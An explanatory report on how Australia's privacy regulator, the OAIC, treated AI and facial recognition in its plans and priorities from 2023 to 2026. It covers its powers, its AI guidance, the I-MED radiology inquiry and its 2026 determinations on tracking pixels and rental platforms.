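# AI, facial recognition and emerging technology in the Australian privacy regulator's plans and priorities, 2023 to 2026

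## The regulator, its powers and its planning documents

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is Australia's national regulator for privacy and freedom of information. Every year it publishes a corporate plan and names the areas it will focus on. Between 2023 and 2026, AI went from a matter to watch to a named priority, alongside facial recognition. The OAIC then mostly issued guidance, conducted inquiries and made findings about particular companies, while the first court-ordered financial penalty under the Privacy Act concerned a hacked pathology business.

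### What the OAIC regulates

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is an independent agency in the Attorney-General's portfolio. It enforces the Privacy Act 1988, upholds the public's right to see government documents under the Freedom of Information Act 1982, and has a smaller role in how the government manages its information. According to the OAIC's *2026–27 Corporate Plan* (2026), another 39 laws and instruments give it work or oblige other bodies to consult it. Its mandates include digital identity, electronic health records and the minimum age for social media, so its staff have much to cover besides AI and face scanning. In the year to June 2026, the office received 11,800 matters, up from 7,717 the year before, and finished 9,123.

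The Information Commissioner heads the office and leads it with the Privacy Commissioner and the Freedom of Information Commissioner. Angelene Falk held both the information and privacy posts for years. According to the OAIC's *2024–25 corporate plan* (2024), the three-commissioner model returned in February 2024, when Carly Kind became Privacy Commissioner and Elizabeth Tydd became Freedom of Information Commissioner. Tydd succeeded Falk as Information Commissioner that August, for a five-year term. Toni Pirani took over as Freedom of Information Commissioner, and Alice Linacre has held that post since September 2025. The law lets any of the three commissioners use the privacy powers, not only the Privacy Commissioner.

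### Why a 1988 law reaches AI

The Privacy Act regulates conduct, whatever the technology. Its central rule, section 15 in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Privacy Act 1988* (1988), forbids the agencies and organisations it covers from any act or practice that breaches an Australian Privacy Principle (APP). The thirteen principles include rules on collecting personal information (APP 3), notifying the person concerned (APP 5), use and disclosure (APP 6), accuracy (APP 10), security (APP 11), and the person's rights to see and correct the information (APPs 12 and 13). They apply without a special AI law when a company uses personal information by feeding customer records into a language model, or when a shop collects it through cameras that compare faces with a watchlist.

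The Act applies a stricter rule to face scanning because it treats certain biometric data as sensitive information, including the numerical template that facial recognition software computes from a face. Under APP 3, unless an exception applies, an organisation may collect sensitive information only if the person consents and the information is reasonably necessary for one of the organisation's functions or activities.

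Two of the exceptions are particularly important for cameras. One covers a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety, where getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The other covers suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct that relates to the organisation's own functions. In both cases, the organisation must also reasonably believe that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent the threat, or to take appropriate action over the suspected wrongdoing. A retailer that scans every customer to catch a few offenders must qualify for one of these exceptions. The central question in the dispute over the hardware chain Bunnings was whether it did.

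The Act covers only personal information, so it does not apply to an AI system that handles no information about identifiable people. It also does not apply to a person acting purely in their own household affairs. Exemptions for small businesses and employee records remain, and *A further stage of privacy reform*, by the law firm Thomsons, notes that a draft Bill of 2026 leaves both unchanged. The same draft would replace APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a single test of whether handling is "fair and reasonable", and would treat information that an AI system infers about a person as collected. The government hoped to legislate by December 2026. The investigations and decisions of the preceding three years were all based on the older principles.

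### The plan, the priorities and the statement of approach

The OAIC plans on a yearly cycle. The portfolio budget statement sets out the office's funding and the outcomes it should produce. The corporate plan describes the activities meant to produce those outcomes and how the office will measure its performance, and the annual report gives the results after the year ends. The Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 requires the corporate plan, which looks four years ahead and is updated every August.

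The performance scores are a limited guide to what became of a promise about AI. One measure in the 2026–27 plan averages six timeliness rates, including the share of Commissioner-initiated investigations finished within 12 months (target 80%) and the share of written enquiries answered within ten working days (target 90%). The average could still look respectable in a year of slow investigations if the office answered enquiries quickly. The plan also counts a result anywhere from 50% to 99% of the target as "substantially met". Because the measure covers only speed, it cannot show whether the office investigated any AI system.

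The OAIC also chooses a short list of regulatory priorities, which sets out where it intends to focus its effort in a given year. For 2025–26, it published four areas of focus on a separate web page, saying it aimed to direct its resources to the areas of greatest impact and concern. The 2026–27 plan itself contains "3 core priorities", which it later labels "strategic impacts" and attributes to a strategic plan for 2026–29. Readers can therefore easily treat the plan and the priorities as one document.

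Behind both stands the statement of regulatory approach, which the OAIC issued in June 2024, according to the OAIC's *Our regulatory approach*. It names no sector and no technology, and it does not change with the financial year. Under the OAIC's *Statement of regulatory approach*, the office is more likely to act on issues:

- that create a risk of substantial harm, especially to vulnerable people and groups;
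- that concern systemic harms or breaches;
- where action is likely to change practice across a sector or market, or to educate or deter;
- that attract significant public interest or concern;
- where action will help to clarify law or policy, especially newer provisions.

Face scanning in a retail chain could meet most of these criteria. It affects very large numbers of people, it is an ongoing practice, other retailers are watching, and the exceptions in APP 3 left real doubt about what the law allowed. A single chatbot error would rank much lower.

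The OAIC does not create a new legal duty when it names a priority. Section 13 of the Privacy Act sets out what counts as an interference with privacy, and section 13F provides that an act or practice outside section 13 is not one. A company's lawful use of facial recognition therefore does not become unlawful because the OAIC lists the technology as a priority.

A matter is more likely to get the OAIC's attention if it falls within the office's listed priorities. In its *Privacy regulatory action policy*, the OAIC undertakes to prioritise matters that fit a sector or practice it has identified, and its *Chapter 1 Privacy complaint handling process* describes complaint handling as "informed by" the priorities too. The OAIC must still investigate any complaint that meets the statutory conditions, whether or not the technology involved is on the list, unless it has grounds to decline the complaint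 or refers it elsewhere.

### From guidance to the courtroom

The OAIC prefers to start with guidance, its mildest tool, and to work with organisations so that they comply voluntarily. Guidance explains how the regulator interprets the principles but cannot add to them, and ignoring it is not in itself a breach of the Act. The office can also assess how an organisation handles personal information, and it can direct a government agency to produce a privacy impact assessment, a written study of how a project will affect people's privacy. It cannot direct a private company to do the same, which is a notable gap because so much of the technology is in private hands.

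The next step is a preliminary inquiry, in which the OAIC may question anyone to help the Commissioner decide whether to investigate. The OAIC can demand documents only once an investigation begins, so at this stage it relies largely on cooperation. A matter can also end here. *What keeps organisations out of the Privacy Commissioner's sights*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, discusses two inquiries that closed without regulatory action, into the airline Qantas and the radiology provider I-MED.

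The Commissioner may investigate in response to a complaint or on their own initiative. The Commissioner must first tell the organisation, and can then require it to hand over information and documents or summon people to answer questions on oath. An investigation does not by itself result in any orders. Because the OAIC generally does not comment on investigations in progress, its silence about a priority is weak evidence that it is not acting on it. It may, however, announce that it has opened an investigation or confirm a matter already in the news.

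After investigating, the Commissioner can make a determination, which is a formal finding that a practice interfered with people's privacy. In a determination, the Commissioner can order the respondent to stop the practice, take specified steps within a set time, publish a statement about what happened, bring in an independent reviewer, or pay compensation, including for hurt feelings and humiliation, but cannot impose a fine.

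The Act requires an organisation to comply with a determination, but provides that the determination is not "binding or conclusive" between the parties. If the organisation refuses, the Commissioner has to ask a federal court for an enforcement order, and the court decides afresh whether there was an interference with privacy. The Administrative Review Tribunal can also review the decision to make the determination, and Bunnings sought such a review.

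Compliance notices and infringement notices are quicker, and the OAIC ranks both as less serious than a determination, even though an infringement notice involves a payment and a determination cannot impose a fine. A compliance notice orders an organisation to fix a breach, and the recipient can ask a federal court to review it. The recipient of an infringement notice can pay a set sum or risk a court case. The OAIC's *Chapter 8 Infringement notices* explains that payment is not an admission of liability. Recipients usually have 28 days to pay.

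Before December 2024, infringement notices under the Privacy Act were for people who refused to give the OAIC information. Both kinds of notice now also cover a list of mostly administrative breaches, such as having no privacy policy, having one that omits required content, or giving people no simple way to opt out of direct marketing.

APP 3 is not on that list, so the OAIC cannot issue a compliance notice to a shop for scanning faces without consent unless the government adds the principle by regulation. It could issue one if the shop left its collection of biometric data out of its privacy policy, which is a less serious breach but much easier to prove. Once an organisation has complied with a notice, however, the Commissioner may not seek a civil penalty for the same conduct.

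The Commissioner's most severe enforcement power is to bring civil penalty proceedings, asking a federal court to impose a financial penalty. The Commissioner can do this without first making a determination. The Act has three tiers of maximum penalty. The lower two are set in penalty units, each worth $364 from 1 July 2026 according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), and the maximum for a company is five times that for an individual.

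| Breach | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Serious interference with privacy (section 13G) | $2.5 million | The greatest of $50 million, three times the benefit gained, or, if the court cannot value the benefit, 30% of adjusted turnover over the breach period |
| Any interference with privacy (section 13H) | 2,000 units, or $728,000 | 10,000 units, or $3.64 million |
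| Listed administrative breach (section 13K) | 200 units, or $72,800 | 1,000 units, or $364,000 |

The *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) added the lower two tiers in December 2024. All three sections remain in the Federal Register of Legislation's compilation dated 4 June 2026. An infringement notice carries a smaller sum than the court maximum. A company normally pays 60 penalty units, or $21,840, but a company listed on the stock exchange pays 200 units for each administrative breach.

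The middle tier probably matters most for new technology. Before it existed, the Commissioner could get a penalty for an interference only by showing that it was serious or repeated, which is hard to do when nobody has tested whether the practice is legal. Now a court that finds an interference but doubts that it was serious can impose a penalty under section 13H instead. In judging seriousness, the court may consider how sensitive the information is, how many people were affected, whether they include children or vulnerable people, and whether the organisation failed to put proper systems in place. The first two factors would weigh heavily in a case about biometric data collected from a crowd of shoppers.

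An older cap of $2.22 million per contravention applies to breaches before 13 December 2022, according to DMAW Lawyers' *OAIC’s privacy compliance sweep*. That figure is a poor guide to what a company will pay. In the case against the telecommunications company Optus, the Commissioner alleged a separate contravention for each of 9.5 million people, which puts the theoretical maximum at about $21 trillion. In the only penalty case that had reached judgment by October 2025, the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs on 8 October to pay $5.8 million over the theft of data from its Medlab Pathology business, the Association of Corporate Counsel reports.

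## 2023 to mid-2025: AI moves from a matter to watch to a stated focus

### The wording of three plans

The OAIC was writing about AI in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the foreword to the OAIC's *Corporate Plan 2022–23* (2022), Angelene Falk wrote that she thought rapid advances in AI, facial recognition, machine learning and biometrics had implications for privacy and access to information. She mentioned these advances mostly as context, and the OAIC made only a weak commitment to "monitor and actively consider" issues with AI and facial recognition that might justify regulatory action.

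A year later, the first of its four focus areas still had the title "Online platforms, social media and high privacy impact technologies". The OAIC's *Corporate Plan 2023–24* (2023) differs from the previous plan in its body text rather than its list of focus areas, most clearly in a sentence that the office revised every August. In 2022, the office wrote that it continued to focus on the online environment and high-impact technologies. In 2023, it added "including facial recognition technology". In the OAIC's *Corporate plan 2024–25* (2024), the ending became "including facial recognition technology and AI".

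| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First focus area | Online platforms, social media and high privacy impact technologies | Same words | "emerging technologies, including AI" |
| Facial recognition | Monitor, and consider for regulatory action | Part of the regulatory focus | Part of the regulatory focus |
| AI in general | Monitor, and consider for regulatory action | Monitor, and discuss with overseas regulators | Part of the regulatory focus |
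| Generative AI | No mention | Seek to understand it, with other regulators | Respond to its privacy risks |

The progression was less orderly than the table suggests. The 2023–24 plan also still listed facial recognition as something to monitor, and cited the earlier joint investigation of Clearview AI as the example of what monitoring could lead to. In 2022 the OAIC had undertaken to focus on business practices that enable surveillance and on algorithms that profile people in ways they may not expect, a description that fits a good deal of commercial AI. The matching passage of the 2023–24 plan contains no equivalent commitment.

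The 2024–25 plan listed AI first among its five focus areas. The OAIC said it would make sure emerging technologies met community expectations and legal requirements, and would target current and emerging harms. In her foreword, Elizabeth Tydd promised "a program of targeted, proactive investigations" to uncover hidden harms in the digital environment and set a standard for industry.

She did not say that these investigations would be about AI. The plan named open investigations into data breaches at Optus, the lender Latitude and the law firm HWL Ebsworth, and into facial recognition at Bunnings and Kmart. None was about training or using a generative model. Although AI was at the top of the list, the plan's discussion of generative AI is mainly about making people aware of the risks and organisations aware of their obligations.

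### What changed between August 2023 and August 2024

The most obvious change was that companies were releasing powerful generative AI tools to the public for free. The OAIC reasoned that this increased the scale of any harm to privacy. It had once needed to watch a few specialist developers, but now it had to consider every business whose staff might paste a customer's file into a chatbot.

The OAIC did its early work on AI through the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which also includes the regulators for competition, communications and online safety. In its 2023–24 plan, the OAIC said it would use the forum to "understand the benefits, risks and harms" of generative AI. It kept this commitment, which was an easy one to meet. The forum published a working paper on large language models on 25 October 2023, and another in August 2024 on multimodal models, which handle images and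 sound as well as text. The OAIC later cited both papers in its own guidance.

The leadership also changed. Falk had held two posts at once, whereas Carly Kind worked only on privacy. Kind later wrote that she had "consistently indicated" that AI and other emerging technologies would be a regulatory priority. Tydd had co-led the group that drafted a national commitment to make the use of AI and automated decision-making more transparent.

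The OAIC also announced a strategic assessment of the office in its 2023–24 plan, to prepare for the return to three commissioners. The consultancy Nous Group carried out the assessment between October 2023 and February 2024 and made nine recommendations to the OAIC, which accepted them all. According to the OAIC, a key recommendation was to move faster towards a more risk-based and "education and enforcement-focused" posture.

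Workload was one reason for the office to choose its targets more carefully. Applications to review freedom of information decisions had grown by an average of 12% a year since the office opened, and old cases had piled up, so it could not look into every new technology. The statement of regulatory approach, which gives priority to tackling systemic and harmful practices, was one of the first products of the review.

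The OAIC's summary of the review does not mention AI, so the review probably had more to do with the promise of proactive investigations than with AI's place at the top of the list. The new commissioners and the spread of chatbots seem more likely causes of AI's ranking, but all of this happened within about a year, so the effects are hard to separate.

### The two guides of October 2024

On 21 October 2024, less than eight weeks after the plan, the OAIC published two guides. *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* is for organisations that buy or use AI tools, and *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* is for those that build them. The second guide uses "developer" broadly, to include firms that fine-tune someone else's model (train it further on a smaller set of data) and foreign companies that carry on business in Australia.

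Kind said in the OAIC's *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business* that the guides "should remove any doubt" about how existing law applies to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia* describes them as a shift from enforcement to proactive guidance. That description is fair for the guides but doubtful for the office as a whole, which had just promised more enforcement and more proactive guidance.

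Developers generally need consent to collect sensitive information, and many photographs qualify because race or a health condition can be inferred from them. Consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and the person must have the capacity to give it. The OAIC does not accept agreement to a general privacy policy as consent to train a model, and it does not treat a website's failure to block scraping, the automated copying of web content, as consent from the people who appear on the site. If a developer has neither consent nor an exception, it must delete the sensitive information from the dataset. Applied strictly, this would prevent most developers from using large scraped collections of faces, because they have no way to ask the people in them for consent.

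For users of AI products, the OAIC adds that telling somebody about a collection does not amount to getting their consent.

Developers must not assume that they can train on data just because it is online. APP 3 requires them to collect personal information by lawful and fair means, and directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The OAIC considers scraping a generally covert method, but does not treat all scraping as unfair. Whether it is unfair depends on what people would expect, how sensitive the information is, what harm could follow, and whether the person concerned made it public.

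A developer that downloads a dataset someone else scraped still faces these questions, because the download is a new collection. If the developer cannot notify people individually, it should consider a public notice describing the kinds of websites it used, with the domain names if possible. The OAIC also considers it good practice to leave a reasonable time between the notice and the training.

APP 10 requires reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, and what is reasonable depends on the model's purpose. A system that writes songs carries less risk than one that summarises insurance claims for an assessor. A developer that intends a model's outputs as guesses does not need perfect accuracy, but it must make the limits clear.

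False statements about an identifiable person are still personal information. When an organisation uses AI to generate or infer personal information, the OAIC treats that as a new collection under APP 3. In one case in the guide, a training company asked a chatbot for fictional workplace scenarios for a course at an Australian prison. One of the scenarios was real. It involved a former employee of the prison and included full names and details from an ongoing court case.

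Buyers should also find out what data a product was trained on and test it before using it with customers. For example, a medical algorithm trained on Swiss patients may perform poorly on Australian ones.

The part on secondary use affects the most businesses, because nearly all of them hold records that they collected for some other reason. Under APP 6, an organisation can use personal information for the purpose it was collected for, but needs consent or an exception to use it for any other purpose. The usual exception applies when the person would reasonably expect the new use and that use is related to the original purpose (directly related, if the information is sensitive).

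The OAIC works through an example in which a bank wants to give a developer its old customer queries so the developer can fine-tune a general language model into a customer chatbot. The queries contain names and addresses.

1. The bank asks whether the developer needs the personal details at all, or whether it can de-identify the queries first.
2. If it cannot, it identifies the purpose for which it collected them, which was to answer each customer's question. Training a chatbot is a different purpose.
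3. It therefore needs consent or an exception. In the example, it tells current and former customers about the plan and gives them a way to opt out.
4. It updates its privacy policy and collection notice, and agrees with the developer on filters to keep customers' details out of the chatbot's answers.

The OAIC contrasts this with a social media company that has held users' posts since 2010. In 2024, the company wants to train a model on them and license it to others, so it changes its privacy policy and goes ahead. The OAIC would not allow this where the new use is too weakly related to the original service and users could not have expected it when they posted. A new privacy policy is generally not enough to change what people expected years earlier.

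The advice on opting out is the least convincing part of the OAIC's guide. The guide tells developers not to infer consent from a failure to object. Yet where a developer cannot clearly show that people would expect their personal information to be used for training, the opening summary recommends consent "and/or" an opt-out, while the quick reference recommends consent "and" an opt-out. If a bank offers only an opt-out, a customer who ignores its message has not consented, so the bank must still rely on the reasonable expectations that are in doubt. A cautious lawyer would ask for consent, but a bank with millions of former customers would probably prefer to read the guide as allowing an opt-out alone.

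Ordinary use of a chatbot can raise the same problem. In the OAIC's example, staff at an insurer paste a customer's claim, including health information, into a public chatbot and ask whether to accept the claim. The insurer has then disclosed that information to the chatbot's owner. If the insurer used a private system that kept the data under its own control, it would be "using" the information rather than disclosing it, though APP 6 would still apply. The OAIC recommends keeping personal information out of public chatbots altogether, as best practice, not as a legal rule.

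The developer guide does not cover security or overseas transfers in any detail, nor how people can see or correct their personal information once a developer has trained a model on it. In January 2026 it still carried its original date of 21 October 2024, so the OAIC had not revised it. In November 2025, the user guide still relied on government proposals from September 2024.

### The I-MED inquiry

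On 19 September 2024, a month before the guides came out, the news site Crikey reported that I-MED, Australia's largest radiology provider, had shared patients' scans to train a diagnostic AI model. The OAIC began preliminary inquiries the next day. I-MED runs 250 clinics and carries out more than six million procedures a year. The scans went to Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai.

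According to the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, I-MED shared fewer than 30 million patient studies and a similar number of diagnostic reports between April 2020 and January 2022. Each study was a complete imaging session, and the studies included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. It argued that it did not have to, because it had de-identified the data so thoroughly that it was no longer personal information.

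I-MED had separated the records from its main dataset and scanned them with text recognition software. It used hashing, which mathematically scrambles each value, to replace names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with codes. It shifted dates at random within a set number of years, grouped unusual values into large cohorts so they would not stand out, and redacted text in and around the edges of the images. Its contract required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and barred it from re-identifying anyone or passing the data on.

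Annalise.ai reported that the process had let personal information through in a very small number of cases, and the companies then deleted or de-identified it. OAIC staff found nothing identifiable in the samples they reviewed, but I-MED and Annalise.ai had supplied those samples. The office never opened an investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents, according to its *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai*.

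Kind closed the matter because she was satisfied that the data was no longer personal information. Under the legal test, a person is not "reasonably identifiable" if working out who they are would be so difficult or costly that there is almost no likelihood of it happening. She accepted that some risk remained but judged it low enough, and she treated the errors as minor.

This meant the OAIC did not have to decide whether patients would reasonably expect a clinic to train AI on their scans. However, the OAIC's own guidance describes de-identifying personal information as itself a secondary use. On that view, I-MED needed a basis under APP 6 for de-identifying the records, and the report does not give one.

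The office began its inquiry after a journalist found the practice, so this was not one of the proactive investigations promised in the plan either. However, Kind cited the office's stated priority as part of the context for her decision to make inquiries.

The OAIC warned against treating the outcome of the I-MED case as an endorsement, and Kind could still open an investigation. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* went further, reporting that the OAIC had cleared the company of wrongdoing. I-MED welcomed the result and maintained in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* that it had followed best-practice frameworks from the OAIC and the national science agency, CSIRO. The OAIC also held the case up as an example of good privacy practice, and law firms have used it as one. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *De-identified data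 and AI* draws lessons from it for other businesses that want to use de-identified data.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. The consumer group CHOICE, in *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, counts I-MED among cases in which the OAIC has let businesses "surreptitiously harvest our data". The secrecy is hard to dispute, since nobody told the patients. Before the outcome, *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans* (Carter and Prictor, 2024) had noted reports that angry patients were avoiding I-MED. The OAIC's *National Health Information Management Conference 2025 keynote* (2025) cited a survey in which 83% of Australians agreed that companies should seek consent before training AI on their data. However, the present Act does not require that consent once the data stops being personal information.

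A more technical objection is that a scan may never be fully anonymous. Thomsons' *AI, medical data, and privacy* asks whether a de-identified X-ray is a "digital fingerprint" that could still identify the patient. I-MED's steps dealt with names, dates and text, and none of those listed in the report altered the anatomy shown. Someone with a named scan of the same patient might therefore be able to match the two. The contract with Annalise.ai made this less likely by requiring the scans to be kept in one secure place and forbidding attempts to identify patients. The finding depends on those controls as well as the edits to the files, so a company that posted the same scans on the open web could not safely rely on it.

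## Mid-2025 to December 2026: AI in the priorities, and what followed

### The priorities of July 2025

In July 2025, the month it closed the I-MED inquiry, the OAIC published its regulatory priorities for 2025–26. AI appeared in two of the four areas of focus. The other two were about government record-keeping and slow responses to freedom of information requests.

Under "Rebalancing power and information asymmetries", the OAIC listed "practices that erode information access and privacy rights in the application of artificial intelligence", along with the rental and property sector, credit reporting, data brokers (firms that trade in personal information), excessive data collection, and advertising technology such as tracking pixels. A tracking pixel is a piece of website code that sends information about what visitors do on the site to another company, often a social media platform.

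The second mention, under "Rights preservation in new and emerging technologies", concerned government use of AI and automated decision-making. That heading also covered facial recognition, other biometric scanning, and location tracking in apps, cars and other devices.

This was much more specific than the previous year's "emerging technologies, including AI". A rental platform or a data broker could now see that the regulator was interested in its industry. The entry on AI in general was still vague, because the OAIC did not say which practices it thought eroded people's rights.

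The OAIC's *Corporate plan 2025–26*, which followed in August, reprinted the list and described some work in progress. The office had "a number of preliminary investigations underway" into concerning practices in new technology, and several full investigations into organisations using emerging and high-impact technologies. It would "continue to scrutinise" the privacy issues that arise when organisations deploy AI. Tydd wrote in her foreword that the office did not want its regulation to hinder the adoption of useful technology.

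### The plan of August 2026 and the minister's expectations

New technology became even more prominent in the 2026–27 plan. One of the plan's three "strategic impacts" is to "embed fairness, accountability and transparency in new technology". Another, on information integrity, includes the outcome that organisations are open about how they adopt and use AI and automated decision-making. Most of the specific technologies named a year earlier no longer appear.

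| | July 2025 priorities | August 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Focus on practices that erode rights | Support safe and responsible adoption; seek openness about its use |
| Government AI and automated decisions | Protect privacy and access to information | Support AI in public services; develop guidance on disclosing automated decisions |
| Facial recognition | Named as a high-impact technology | Update the guidance |
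| Tracking pixels, data brokers, rental technology | Named | Not named |
| Location tracking in cars | Named | Not named |

The OAIC also went from saying in 2025 that it would "scrutinise" issues arising from the deployment of AI to saying in 2026 that it would "support the safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy", particularly to make public services more efficient.

The government had asked for something close to this. The Attorney-General, the minister responsible for the OAIC, sends it a statement of expectations about once a year. In the OAIC's *Statement of Expectations for 2026* (2026), the minister asked the office to focus primarily on minimising privacy harms, but also to balance risk mitigation with "efficiency, growth and dynamism". The OAIC repeated that phrase in its August plan, where it promised to support the government's productivity objective. The minister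 asked for attention to "new and emerging technologies" without mentioning AI, so the emphasis on AI adoption seems to have come from the OAIC itself and from the wider government plan for AI in the public service, which the OAIC cites.

Tydd (2026) replied on 16 April with *Statement of Intent*, in which she undertook to fulfil the 2025–26 priorities and named AI and data brokerage as examples. She also promised to use "coercive and compulsory powers when required". The August plan's softer language therefore did not withdraw any enforcement promise, and the plan still lists "robust and proportionate" enforcement as an outcome. But a company planning to deploy AI would find the 2026 plan more welcoming than the previous one.

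It is unclear whether the OAIC issued a separate list of priorities for 2026–27. The August 2026 plan does not contain one, unlike the previous plan. The office said in July 2025 that its list would guide it "over this year and into the next", so that list may still apply.

### Investigations into emerging technology

The preliminary investigations mentioned in the 2025–26 plan are hard to trace because the OAIC did not name the companies or the technologies. I-MED was not among them, since that inquiry had closed nearly three weeks before Tydd signed the plan. Three full investigations can be traced to determinations, one in September 2025 on Kmart's use of facial recognition and two in 2026 on rental technology and tracking pixels.

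#### Tracking pixels

In October and November 2024, OAIC staff scanned the websites of 50 health service providers, including mental health helplines, fertility clinics and abortion services. Kind reports in *Your life, pixelated* that 52% of the sites used a third-party tracking pixel. Of those, 77% did not mention it in their privacy policies. Staff then looked more closely at 12 sites, all of which used a Meta pixel. The pixels sent out the full address of each page a person visited, along with their searches and button clicks. On a health site, this information can reveal an eating disorder or a sexually transmitted infection.

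Many of the organisations did not know what was on their websites. One found 50 active pixels it did not need, which had built up over the years after it hired an outside firm to run the site. None of the 12 had written a privacy impact assessment before using pixels.

Several argued that the data was anonymous because names and phone numbers were hashed, but the OAIC did not accept this. Hashing a phone number in the same way always gives the same code, so a platform that already holds its users' numbers can hash them too and look for matches. I-MED had also used hashing, but under a contract that forbade re-identification, whereas many advertisers install a pixel to match visitors to their social media profiles.

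On 11 June 2026, Kind made determinations against the telehealth company Medmate and the fertility provider Monash IVF. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner finds privacy breaches in third party tracking pixel investigation* (2026), using pixels to track visitors to health-related websites and target them with social media advertising amounts to collecting sensitive information, which requires consent. IDM's *Regulator Orders Health Providers to Halt Pixel Tracking* reports that both companies had 60 days to stop the tracking and had to destroy the data where the law allowed. Information Age's *Health data secretly fed to Meta via tracking pixels* notes that neither paid a fine.

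#### Rental technology

The rental case was about 2Apply, InspectRealEstate's platform for tenancy applications. It had processed more than 8.5 million applications, according to *Landmark privacy determination puts rent tech platforms on notice* (2026), an article in The Conversation. In April 2026, Kind found that 2Apply had collected more information than it needed, including applicants' gender, citizenship status and visa expiry dates, and had done so by unfair means.

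The finding of unfairness is of more interest to other technology companies. The OAIC's *RentTech platforms must stop unfair and excessive personal information collection* describes the decision as the office's first to consider how the design of an online form steers people's choices. The form used "confirmshaming" (emotive language that makes people feel guilty for declining) and bundled several consents into one request. Renters could hardly refuse because housing was scarce. In the determination, OAIC's *IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy) [2026] AICmr 24* (2026), Kind also rejected the idea that such a platform is just a "middleman" between renters and agents.

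The OAIC also applied the rule on fair means to web scraping in its 2024 guide for AI developers. If the reasoning in the determination holds, an AI app that pressures people into handing over their data could face the same objection. The reasoning may not hold, however, as the law firm Mallesons reports that InspectRealEstate has asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the determination. The determination also ordered InspectRealEstate to bring in an independent reviewer.

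Both sets of cases fit the 2025–26 priorities closely, but the priorities did not cause them. The OAIC opened the pixel investigations in December 2024 and the 2Apply investigation in March 2025, months before it published the list, so the list at least partly described work the office had already chosen. The OAIC called both sets of investigations "year-long", but by its own dates the pixel investigations took about 18 months. Both exceeded its 12-month target for such investigations.

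#### Cars, data brokers and AI services

In July 2025 the OAIC named connected cars and data brokers as areas of concern, but it set no task or date by which its progress could be checked. Neither the 2Apply decision nor the pixel decisions dealt with either area.

The OAIC did not rule on AI services in its 2026 determinations either. The I-MED inquiry remains the clearest example of the OAIC examining AI training data. Developers must still rely mainly on the October 2024 guides to judge how the regulator would treat scraped training data or a chatbot that leaks personal information.

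### The privacy policy sweep and the first notices

In January 2026, the OAIC began its first compliance sweep, a review of about 60 organisations' privacy policies. MinterEllison's *OAIC ramps up privacy enforcement* describes the sweep as following through on Kind's earlier signals that the office would rely more on enforcement. The OAIC chose businesses that collect information from people in person, such as pharmacies, licensed venues and car rental companies. It paid particular attention to high-risk businesses, including some that had suffered a data breach.

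Kind later said that a significant proportion of them did not comply (Neely, 2026, *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*). On 3 December 2026, the OAIC announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time. *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026) links the notices to the sweep and reports that businesses often explained their in-person collection poorly.

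The OAIC's 2025–26 plan listed the use of these notices among the reforms the office would put into effect. The office issued them five months after that financial year ended and almost two years after the powers began. Although the sweep was not about AI, it showed that the office was willing to penalise a business for a defective privacy policy. A week later, privacy policies had to start covering AI and other automated systems.

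### The duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, an organisation must disclose in its privacy policy that it uses computer programs to make important decisions about people. The duty comes from the 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act. It applies to any business or government agency that the Act already covers, so most small businesses remain outside it. IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land* (2026) sets out the conditions:

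- a computer program makes the decision, or substantially helps to make it;
- the program uses personal information;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.

The duty applies whether the program is a set of fixed rules in old software, a machine learning model or a generative AI tool. It covers every qualifying decision made on or after 10 December, even if the organisation built the program years ago. Besides loans, IDM's examples include an insurer setting a premium, an agency refusing a benefit, an employer screening job applicants, and a healthcare provider using software to support a diagnosis.

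The policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help make.

Suppose a bank runs each loan application through a scoring program that looks at the applicant's income, debts and repayment history. The program approves the strongest applications automatically and recommends a decision on the rest to a loan officer. The automatic approvals clearly fall under the duty, even though they favour the applicant, because getting a loan also significantly affects a person's interests. The recommendations probably fall under it too if officers rely on the score, because the program then substantially helps to make the decision. The bank would have to state in its policy that it uses computer programs to decide and to help decide loan applications, and that the programs use financial details and repayment history.

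A customer whom the bank refused could learn from this that a program was probably involved, but not what score they got or why it was too low, because a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions rather than individual ones. The duty is modest, but it might help a journalist, a consumer group or the OAIC find out which banks use such programs, which is difficult when nobody has to disclose them.

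The hardest question is how much help from a program counts as substantial. Software that merely sorts job applications by date surely falls short, but if it ranks the applicants and a manager reads only the top ten, the ranking in effect eliminates everyone else. Guidance from the OAIC could settle many such cases in practice. Tydd promised guidance in April 2026, but the office was still developing it at the time of the August plan, less than four months before the duty began.

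An organisation that ignores the duty risks an infringement notice. Neely points out that leaving required content out of a privacy policy can bring one even if nobody has complained or come to harm. The OAIC can also check a privacy policy without visiting the organisation, as it did in the sweep. An organisation that uses a program and never mentions it is much harder to detect, because its policy looks the same as that of an organisation that uses no program.

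### The OAIC's own use of AI

In its February 2025 AI transparency statement, which ANU Cybernetics' *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* preserves, the OAIC said it did not use AI for any of its "regulatory, operational, or administrative functions". By April 2026, Tydd was considering using chatbots to handle complaints, and AI to search for records and black out text when responding to freedom of information requests.

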